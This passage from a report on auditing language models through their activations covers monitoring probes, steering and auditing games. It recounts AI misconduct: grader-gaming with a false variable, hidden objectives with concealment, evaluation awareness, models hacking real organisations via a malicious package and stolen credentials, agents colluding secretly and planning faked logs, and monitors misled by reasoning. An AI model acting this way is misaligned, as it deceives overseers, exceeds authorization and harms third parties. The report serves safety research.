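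Sinha then retrained the monitors on exposed cases only and tested them on the steps before the tool call. The stricter test kept all cases with the same user task together, so that no task appeared in both the training and test data:

| Monitor | AUROC | AUROC, stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 0.853 | 0.795 |
| TF-IDF on the visible text | 0.855 | 0.780 |
| Nearest-average probe | 0.763 | 0.747 |
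| Classifier on NLA verbalizations | 0.570 | 0.565 |

Commitment is therefore predictable up to two steps ahead, but word frequencies predict it as well as activations do. The probe may have learned which tasks and wordings tend to get Qwen to comply, which is also visible in the text, so the result doesn't show that it detected a hidden decision. Both the probe and the text classifier would also raise many false alarms. To catch 90% of the unsafe cases, the probe would flag 34% of the ignored attacks, and the text classifier 39%.

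The verbalizations lost most of the signal, though averaging over three samples per activation raised the AUROC from 0.570 to 0.704. Qwen also predicted its own compliance poorly. When Sinha showed it the same context and asked how likely it was to comply, its answers had an AUROC of 0.615, although it could detect almost perfectly whether an attack was present.

Activations had a clearer advantage for exposure, where the probe scored 1.000 and the best text classifier scored 0.908. Results on new attacks were mixed. With four unfamiliar attack templates, the logistic probe fell to 0.572, while the nearest-average probe scored 0.756 and TF-IDF scored 0.794. On a set of travel tasks, the nearest-average probe scored 0.837 and TF-IDF scored 0.717, but only 15 of those cases were unsafe.

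Sinha repeated the experiment on two other models:

| Model | Usual training: exposure | Usual training: commitment | Exposed cases only: probe | Exposed cases only: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.672 | 0.853 | 0.855 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.282 | 0.835 | 0.896 | 0.945 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.957 | 0.785 | 0.912 | 0.921 |

With the usual training, the Mistral probe learned commitment but ranked exposure backward, giving ignored attacks lower scores than clean cases. One likely reason is that 313 of its 353 negative examples were ignored attacks. The OLMo probe learned both properties. An auditor can't tell from the training method alone which of these properties a probe has learned, and has to test for each separately. In the stricter test, the Mistral probe scored 0.856 and the text classifier 0.806, while on OLMo both scored 0.905.

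These results may explain some of the disagreement over whether probes can give advance warning. Sinha discusses a negative result by Fomin, David and LeVi, who found a direction that separated their constructed examples perfectly (AUROC 1.000). But it fired in none of 143 real contexts they audited, and in none of 342 further cases where the model went on to act unsafely. Their best probe for future behavior reached an AUROC of 0.801. Sinha attributes the failure to the probe learning the situation from its training examples rather than the action. This is plausible because changing the training examples fixed a similar failure on Qwen, but Sinha did not rerun the other team's data.

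All three models were tested on the same benchmark, the agents chose a next action instead of completing a live task, and no attacker adapted to the monitor. But the distinction between being exposed to an attack and acting on it applies well beyond this benchmark. Alerts from MechAudit, the all-layer attack detector, are also evidence only of exposure.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

If a verbalization explains why a model did something, it should help someone predict what the model would do in slightly different circumstances. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a large scale in *Would this change your answer?*

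In one of their examples, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script, and it wrote that the function call `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The function's misleading parameter names, `max` and `min`, caused the error. After the researchers renamed them `a` and `b`, the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses.

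An automated pipeline found thousands of unexpected behaviors like this one and measured how edits to the prompt changed them. The researchers turned the results into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behavior occurred by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, they used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by at most 15. A language model read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads activations. These are the AUROCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma:

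| Evidence | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the three models, and two made Gemini significantly worse. The researchers got the same result when the claims were about Qwen3-8B. They also had another model optimize the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this didn't improve the results.

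The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behavior, but almost never how the feature affected the behavior. An NLA stated this causal link outright for only 3 of 479 true claims. Looser hints of the link were common, but adding them to the prediction from the transcript raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

The verbalizations sometimes helped. When Gemma misexplained a piece of decompiled code, they suggested that it was repeating a memorized association, and Opus correctly raised its estimate from 0.25 to 0.72. In another case, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned, having copied the name from another tool's default setting. The verbalizations were about famous streamers, which misled Opus into concluding that changing the default would make no difference.

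The result is hard to attribute to bias against the tools, since the team includes developers of both activation oracles and NLAs. However, the test covered only behaviors whose causes could be found by editing the prompt, and the predictors could not experiment on the model. The same kinds of tools have worked on models given a secret through fine-tuning, where the secret stands out because it appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of ordinary behavior is usually in the prompt, and the difficulty is knowing which part mattered.

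For causes of that kind, an auditor can run the edit. A full investigation cost about $2 in API calls. Interpretability tools are more valuable for questions that no clean edit can answer, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested drove a behavior. Karvonen and colleagues treat their result as a bad sign for those harder cases, where nobody can check the tools' outputs.

An auditor may get many of the same hypotheses by asking a language model as by using a verbalizer. This matters because verbalizers are often defended as a source of hypotheses for other methods to test. Karvonen and colleagues took four behaviors that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had investigated with NLAs and described each behavior, but not its cause, to two older Claude models. For every behavior, the NLA's suggested cause was among the model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time.

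### Patching

To test whether a model uses some information, a researcher has to change the activation and see what happens. Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. The tutorial *Activation Patching the Residual Stream* asks Llama 3.3 70B whether Brad Pitt, Isaac Newton or Michael Jackson has a profession in common with Albert Einstein. A second prompt replaces Einstein with Taylor Swift, which changes the right answer to Jackson. The score for "Isaac" is 20.06 in the Einstein run and 16.38 in the Swift run. The tutorial then reruns the Swift prompt once for every layer and position, each time replacing a single hidden state with its counterpart from the Einstein run, and computes

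effect = (patched score − 16.38) / (20.06 − 16.38)

A patch that raised the score to 19.14 would restore three-quarters of the difference, for an effect of 0.75. The effect was largest at "Einstein" in the early layers, but by layer 34 it was largest at the last position, so the information that decided the answer had apparently arrived there.

A successful patch shows that the new hidden state is enough to change the answer in that run. But the patch replaces the whole state, so it doesn't show which feature mattered or which component wrote it. Researchers can patch just a few directions instead, but the result can be misleading. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which such a patch changed the output through a normally dormant pathway, so it only looked as if the intended feature had changed.

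### Ablation

Ablation deletes something from the activation to see whether the model needs it. The simplest version removes a probe's direction w, scaled to length 1:

h′ = h − (h · w) w

Researchers often conclude that the model needed the information if its performance falls after the deletion, and that it didn't if nothing changes. Jiang argues that neither conclusion follows, because the information is usually still there. Suppose an activation stores the same value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe uses the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can recover y perfectly from the second coordinate. The model fails at the task if it used the first coordinate, but performs as before if it used the second.

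Jiang tested this on small models trained on simple tasks, such as tracking whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of ones so far. After each deletion Jiang checked, a newly fitted probe matched the original probe's accuracy. Jiang then removed directions one at a time, fitting a new probe after each removal, until no linear probe beat chance or the procedure reached its limit.

The models depended on the information even on two tasks where deleting one direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9%, a result that would normally suggest they ignored it. Deleting the full set of directions removed 78 to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while deleting random sets of the same size removed at most 3.9%.

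Before interpreting an ablation, an auditor should therefore fit a new probe to the altered activations and compare the damage with that from random deletions. Even then, the procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, and the removal was incomplete in most tests on larger, pretrained models. In one of these models, Pythia-160M, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7. So the layer where information is easiest to detect may be the wrong place to test whether the model uses it.

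### Steering with an edited verbalization

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering to test whether a verbalization described something the model used. They had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before the second line, the NLA's verbalization suggested that the model planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into vectors, and they added the difference Δ to the hidden state at the line break:

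h′ = h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength. If h is (3, 4), Δ is (0.2, 0) and α is 0.5, the formula adds (2.5, 0), which points in the same direction as Δ and is half as long as h.

When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" were about equally common as the new rhyme. Some of the other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

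The disappearance of "rabbit" is weak evidence by itself, because a large enough vector could disrupt almost any plan. The appearance of "mouse" is stronger evidence, but the edited text contained that word, so the vector may have made the word more likely without changing a plan.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalization and steered Opus with the resulting difference vector. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, even though the edit didn't specify a number. This is better evidence that the model's choice depended on how it represented the reward. However, the original behavior was fragile and did not seem to be reproducible through Anthropic's public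 API.

These successes show that editing these directions can change the model's output in a way that matches the edit's meaning. They don't prove that the model used the same directions in the original run, since steering can also work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. They also don't show that the rest of the verbalization is true; the couplet's verbalization, for example, included confabulated lines of verse.

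A failed edit is also hard to interpret. When the researchers replaced the hidden state with the edited reconstruction instead of adding a difference, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, using an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) adds that even a close reconstruction of an activation may not reproduce the behavior that goes with it, so a good reconstruction score can't replace a test of behavior.

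Steering experiments also need a random vector of the same length as a control, and a strength low enough for the control to be useful. *VERS* (2026) edited verbalizations to change how often a reasoning model doubted itself. The model's next paragraph began with doubt 8.8% of the time at ordinary points and 96.5% of the time just before a paragraph starting with "Wait". The researchers kept the strength, α, at 0.25 because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt, so they could not have told whether the meaning of an edit mattered.

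### New data and new checkpoints

A reading that passes these tests may still fail on other data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect malicious prompts. They were more than 98% accurate on data like their training set, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns instead of harmfulness.

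Changing the model can also break a probe, even if the data stays the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, updated the models, and counted how often a probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05. Fine-tuning caused such a drop in 43 to 54% of cases, compared with 1 to 3% for quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision. Probes for private information were the most fragile, with drops of this size in 57% of cases across all the updates, compared with 8% for probes that predict refusals. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still present but in a different direction.

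A probe can stop working as intended even if its AUROC stays the same. Suppose four harmless prompts score 1, 2, 3 and 4, two harmful ones score 6 and 7, and any score of 5 or more triggers an alert. If an update adds 2 to every score, the probe still ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one, but half of the harmless prompts now trigger alerts.

Shire and Kim found this pattern in public model updates (*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, 2026). They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and left the probes and thresholds unchanged. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. No AUROC changed by more than 0.0058, so a check based on AUROC alone would have missed the problem.

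Duan repaired stale probes without new labels by learning a map between the old and new activations. When Shire and Kim tested this kind of repair, it preserved the AUROC but often left the false-positive rate far from its target. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts worked better, and restored the rate in all nine tests from the first phase of their study. Routine model updates make probes stale unintentionally, but research that Shire and Kim review shows that people can also deliberately make models evade internal monitors.

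## What have audits of real models found?

Auditors of a real model don't have a list of its problems to check their findings against, so if they find nothing, they may simply have missed something. Researchers therefore also practice on models with a planted problem, in an exercise called an auditing game. One group trains the model to have the problem, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it.

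### A planted objective

For a 2025 paper, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. (A reward model grades a language model's answers during training.) As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it, the model first trained on synthetic documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but others were not, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An auditor might notice one of these habits, such as adding chocolate to an omelette recipe, but to succeed they must find the objective behind all of them.

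Human research teams played this auditing game first, but each team could play only once because it then knew the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* used AI agents, which can start over any number of times. A single agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of runs. Agents often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many of them in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers developed the agents using this game, so the agents may do worse on a new one.

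Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data mattered most for winning. But the main interpretability tool, a sparse autoencoder, helped only if its own training data included the fake Oxford documents. It may have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search for incriminating text. In a real audit, such documents may be extremely rare or absent.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether NLAs, which translate activations into text, could help an auditor who didn't have the documents. They trained an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on generic text only, using the same layer just before the middle of the model. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the game. The agent won if its report established that the model knew its habits exploited documented flaws in reward models.

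Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12 to 15% of the time. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, ran the NLA across the response and found verbalizations that mentioned known reward-model biases. Some mentioned the Oxford study even when the prompt was generic.

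A 13% success rate is more useful than it sounds, because an auditor can run the agent many times. If ten runs were independent, at least one would succeed 75% of the time. But someone would still have to recognize the correct report among the ten.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the comparison. The NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the Oxford documents. The verbalizer could in principle have drawn on that knowledge instead of reading it from the activation. Using such a copy is fair, since a real audit would do the same, but it makes the result weaker evidence about what the activations contained. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because they thought the earlier rules gave too little. This change may well be fair, but it favors agents with an NLA.

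The choice of layer also mattered. Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so an auditor with only that NLA would probably have missed the connection between them. NLAs mainly helped the agents connect an odd habit to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

Agents that could search only the pretraining documents did well without an NLA, and having one was almost a distraction. Agents that could search all of the training data did worse, because they assumed the problem came from the later stages of training and looked mainly there. An NLA helped these agents.

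*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's regular pre-release audit on models trained to sabotage the company. A human working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two benign models. However, the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing, so the result is only modest reassurance that the audit would catch a model that hides its sabotage.

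### Tracing odd behavior before release

Anthropic has used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Nobody planted the problems in these models, so the researchers needed an independent way to check what the verbalizations suggested.

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. One user who got a reply in Russian had mentioned vodka, but this did not seem to cause the switch. The verbalizations referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers also counted references to languages in the verbalizations for five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. References to the eventual language appeared well before the model wrote anything in it, while references to other foreign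 languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer was not just mentioning languages at random.

The model seemed fixated on the idea that the user's "real" first language was not English. This led the researchers to suspect that some prompts in the fine-tuning data had been translated into English while their responses stayed in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess the expected language from subtle cues. The researchers later found such pairs in the training data. The case is convincing because the verbalizations led to a prediction that could be checked against the data itself. Retraining without the faulty data would show whether it was the whole cause.

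NLA verbalizations also helped researchers trace "answer thrashing" in Opus 4.6 to its training data. The model would calculate the right answer to a mathematics problem, such as 24, but keep writing a wrong one, such as 48. The researchers already suspected that it had memorized problems with incorrect answers.

In another test, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and told it to use a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could have been an attempt to deceive the user. The verbalizations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model noticed the discrepancy but did not plan to deceive.

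To check this, they used attribution graphs, which estimate how features inside the model contribute to an output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on both its own result and the tool's, but more on its own. The graphs support the account of where 491 came from, but they are much weaker evidence about intent, since a model that planned to hide the tool's result could also have computed its own answer first.

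In the most worrying case, from a training transcript of Mythos Preview, the model used a macro (a short script that automates steps) despite instructions not to, and added the variable `No_macro_used=True` to its script. The verbalizations described the variable as a way to mislead the task's grader, although the model's written output never mentioned a grader.

The evidence for this reading is less direct than in the Russian case. The researchers studied hidden reasoning about graders further in Opus 4.6, using the experiment where even numbers earned a reward and steering changed the model's choice. That experiment shows that a Claude model can respond to a reward without mentioning it, but not that Mythos Preview did so here. Still, the variable is false regardless of what the model was thinking, and a careful reader of the script might have suspected the same motive that the NLA made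 explicit.

### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But one verbalization of its activations read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

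To measure how common such unspoken suspicion is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls. They verbalized the activation at each token, and a language model graded the verbalizations. A transcript counted as "aware" if the grader flagged any of the 50. The hardest part was distinguishing references to a test of the model from descriptions of the task. For example, "this is a safety evaluation context" counted, but a reference to the format of an Indian chemistry exam did not. Two of the researchers graded 186 verbalizations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

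They applied this measure to 16 evaluations and to ordinary use:

| Transcripts | Share counted as aware |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test for destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Real claude.ai conversations | Under 1% |

Both flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated 4% as a rough noise level. The measure exceeded 5% on ten of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion. The model voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test.

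The exact percentages depend on the rule for combining tokens. With 50 tokens sampled per transcript, if each verbalization had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. With a 1% chance, about 40% would. Sampling 100 tokens would raise both figures. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A score of 26% does not mean that the model is 26% confident it is being tested, or that it suspects a test 26% of the time.

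The measure can also miss awareness that the model states in writing. On the blackmail test, it gave a lower rate of awareness than the model's written statements did. One reason is that a sample of 50 random tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss the few sentences where the model mentions a test. But even the verbalizations of tokens right next to those sentences often showed no sign of awareness, and the researchers don't yet know why.

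Nobody can observe what a model believes, so there is no ground truth to settle such cases. The researchers could only change things that should make the model more or less suspicious and check whether the measure changed in the same direction. Besides comparing evaluations with real use, they tried two such changes.

One check was to rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. The other check was to steer the model with a vector for being tested, computed by comparing a prompt that mentioned testing with one that didn't. Adding the vector raised the measure on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it lowered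 the measure on all six.

The steering result is weaker support than it looks, because the researchers put the signal into the same activations that the verbalizer then read. It shows that the NLA can detect such a signal, not that the signal was already there. The realistic prompts are a better test, but they also changed the text, so a verbalizer that merely described the text would also mention benchmarks less often. A verbalization that names SWE-bench might also reflect only familiarity with the format, not suspicion of a test. Together, the results are good evidence that Opus 4.6 represents some evaluations differently from ordinary use without saying so, but they don't establish how much this affects its behavior.

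A simpler method is to ask the model afterward whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this might work, as might linear probes. But they object that a follow-up question lets the model connect clues it had not connected at the time, and that a deceptive model might lie.

### Activation evidence in Anthropic's incident investigation

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic said at the time that the models appeared to attack real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. It based this on the models' written reasoning, which regularly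 described the internet as simulated.

In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment and took back that explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It also disclosed a fourth incident, which it has not yet examined as closely.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. Its task was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve secret information. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security vendors that scan new packages. One system leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the vendor's live database. Throughout, its reasoning mostly described the environment as a simulation or explained away signs that it was real.

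The investigators read the model's reasoning, asked it questions at different points in the transcript, and reran it from edited versions. They also examined its activations with NLAs and a tool called the template lens, or T-lens. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. If an activation looks like those that usually come before "perhaps", the model may be representing uncertainty even if it writes something confident. The investigators used both tools on Mythos 5 and applied NLAs to an internal research model involved in another of the incidents:

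| What the tool picked up | How often | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| T-lens: words of uncertainty where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in a matched control |
| NLA: "this is real" where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None given |
| NLA: rationalization in Mythos 5's answers that its actions were harmless | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | None given |
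| NLA: rationalization where the research model said it would stop if the target were real, but continued | 10 of 210 answers (5%) | No reliable signal when it accepted the target was real and stopped |

In one example behind the 19%, Mythos 5 wrote that it was on a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, while the NLA described a real one. The investigators made sure the nearby text contained no doubts about whether the environment was real, since the verbalizer could have picked those up. But the page did come from Stripe, so the verbalizer may have been describing the page rather than a doubt the model had. It would help to know how often NLAs produce "this is real" when a model is in an actual simulation.

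Anthropic also gives an innocent explanation for the signs of rationalization. The investigators had asked the model about its situation, and it was writing an argument that everything was simulated. A verbalization such as "building a justification for continuing" may just describe that text. The research model's results include a comparison group, but Anthropic doesn't say how large it was. At a rate of 10 in 210, a group of 15 answers would contain no such signal about half the time.

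Some of the activation evidence counted against hidden doubts. In the research model's original transcript, the NLAs showed a consistent sign of rationalization at only one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real. Otherwise, the investigators found no evidence that the model was hiding uncertainty or had an unspoken belief that its surroundings were real.

Anthropic concludes that the activation results for Mythos 5 are inconclusive on their own, but weakly suggest that its statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. The behavioral experiments provided more evidence. Mythos 5 could evidently recognize signs that the system was real, but rarely did so during the incident. When separate copies of the model saw each tool output by itself, they judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly stated this in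 its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

The investigators also reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to uploading the package. When they added evidence that the environment was real, the model said the target might be real about 88% of the time, up from 11%. But it took actions outside its sandbox about 45% of the time in either case. It abandoned its original route every time only when a line in the tool output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to upload the package. The model's doubts about the simulation made little difference to what it did, which may matter more for preventing another incident than whether it "really" believed in the simulation.

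Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's offline monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the model's reasoning persuaded it that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning wouldn't work in every case. The monitor caught the research model's incident only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused.

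Anthropic's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three original incidents. Their probe scores flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, even without the instructions. But many of these turns came before the model had reached the internet, when it was still doing the hacking exercise it had been given. The classifiers detect hacking, so an investigator can't use them to find when an authorized exercise turned into an attack on a real company.

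Anthropic then tested newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true. The test therefore can't show what they would do if they mistook a real system for a simulation, as happened in the original incident. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 still sometimes show biased reasoning, but much less often than older models.

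### Investigations by outsiders

OpenAI had a much larger incident that July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI.

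METR names two main sources of data: a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning. Neither contains activations. The investigators also couldn't query the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. Recomputing hidden states from a transcript requires the model, so any activation evidence would have had to come from recordings OpenAI had already made.

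The transcripts were still very informative, because the agents often wrote openly about cheating. Many had impossible tasks and wanted to trick the automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. At least 20% clearly expressed interest in tampering with those transcripts. One wrote that it could create a log "with sanitized fake trajectory". Mythos 5, by contrast, kept insisting that its environment was simulated. Activation evidence would probably have added less to the OpenAI investigation, at least about motive.

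But the transcripts weren't fully reliable. At least 96 of them, about 7%, contained faked tool calls, in which the recorded command was not the one that ran. All the faked calls METR found were small, obvious tests, though it can't rule out subtler ones. Many transcripts were also millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied heavily on agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing.

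Activations would not have solved the problem of scale. If 1,300 transcripts had a million tokens each, verbalizing one token in a thousand would produce about 650 million tokens of text for a person or model to read. Sampling that sparsely could also miss a brief signal, as sampling 50 tokens per response did on the blackmail test.

OpenAI's response also focused on text and actions. The company said it now watches its agents' chains of thought, tool use and actions much more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

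Outside testers have also found problems. In August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during AISI's cybersecurity testing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that, unlike in Anthropic's incidents, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

METR has since agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can build on its analysis. Outside researchers can check Anthropic's reading of the text but not the NLA and T-lens results, because only Anthropic can record the activations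 those results depend on.

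## What are the costs and risks of keeping hidden states as audit records?

When METR investigated OpenAI's agents, it had no stored activations and, for most of the agents, no model that could recompute them. Developers could avoid this problem by saving hidden states as their models run. The files would be very large, though, and someone who obtained them could often reconstruct the users' prompts.

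### How large the files are

The size of a recording is

bytes = layers × tokens × width × bytes per number

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and usually runs with two-byte numbers. Saving the hidden states from every layer therefore takes 262,144 bytes per token, or 2.6 GB for a 10,000-token transcript. Saving only one layer takes 82 MB. The transcript takes about 40 KB when stored as four-byte token IDs, so the hidden states from all layers are about 65,000 times as large.

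Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) estimate in *TOPLOC* that saving only the last layer's states for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each would take 6.7 TB for the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Saving all 80 layers would take more than 500 TB. Ordinary event logs are much smaller. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) assumes 512 bytes per event, so a million agent runs with a thousand events each would produce about 0.5 TB of logs a day. If each run were 10,000 tokens long and used the 8B model, the full hidden states for all the runs would take about 2,600 TB a day.

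Saving activations with more bytes per number than the model used can double these figures. Khatri's Undercurrent passes vLLM activations to its probes as four-byte numbers. If the model computed them as two-byte numbers, the extra bytes add no information, and a probe can convert the vectors back to two bytes before saving them.

### What each option loses

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's database, and six months later an investigator asks whether it represented the database as real. The operator's only probe at the time was for deception. How far the investigator gets depends on what the operator kept:

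| Kept from a 10,000-token run | Size | Possible without rerunning the model |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 layers | 2.6 GB | Train new probes on any layer, follow trajectories |
| Every fourth layer | 655 MB | The same, for eight layers |
| One layer | 82 MB | Train new probes on that layer, or use an NLA made for it |
| One layer, shortened to 128 numbers per token | 2.6 MB | Train new probes on the shortened vectors |
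| One probe score per token | 40 KB | Look up the old scores |
| Token numbers only | 40 KB | Read the text |

Even the 2.6 GB recording can't fully replace the model. Patching, ablation and steering change an activation and then continue the computation, which requires the weights. The recording would show what each layer added to the stream, but not how much came from attention and how much from the MLP.

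An operator who keeps one layer has to guess which one future auditors will need. In the auditing game, only the NLA for the earlier layer revealed the connection to reward models. The operator also has to guess which token positions to keep. Guo and colleagues saved every layer but only at the last prompt token, which would take 262 KB per run in the example model, however long the run was. That suits a study of attacks in the prompt, but it wouldn't help investigate the deleted database if the agent first saw the database thousands of tokens later.

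Shortening the vectors with a random matrix, as Guo and colleagues did for their detector, saves much more space. But many different states have the same shortened version, so nobody can recover the original exactly. An NLA can't decode the shortened vector, and an existing probe can only approximate its usual score. Keeping only the scores takes even less space, but if the probe later turns out to have detected the wrong thing, auditors can't score the old states again.

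Operators usually get the best value by keeping the text and the model, then recomputing the hidden states when they need them. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take about 16 GB, the same as the full hidden states of six transcripts. After that, each new transcript adds only 40 KB. Recomputing is also faster than the original run. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *DiFR* that a model often processes finished text three to five times as fast as it generates text. The operator should save token numbers as well as text, because a tokenizer may split the same text differently the second time. The drawback is that someone has to keep the old model working for years and let investigators use it.

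An operator can also store some layers and recompute the others. For example, an operator who keeps every fourth layer can recompute the three in between from the nearest stored one, without loading the rest of the model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to verify the work of cloud providers.

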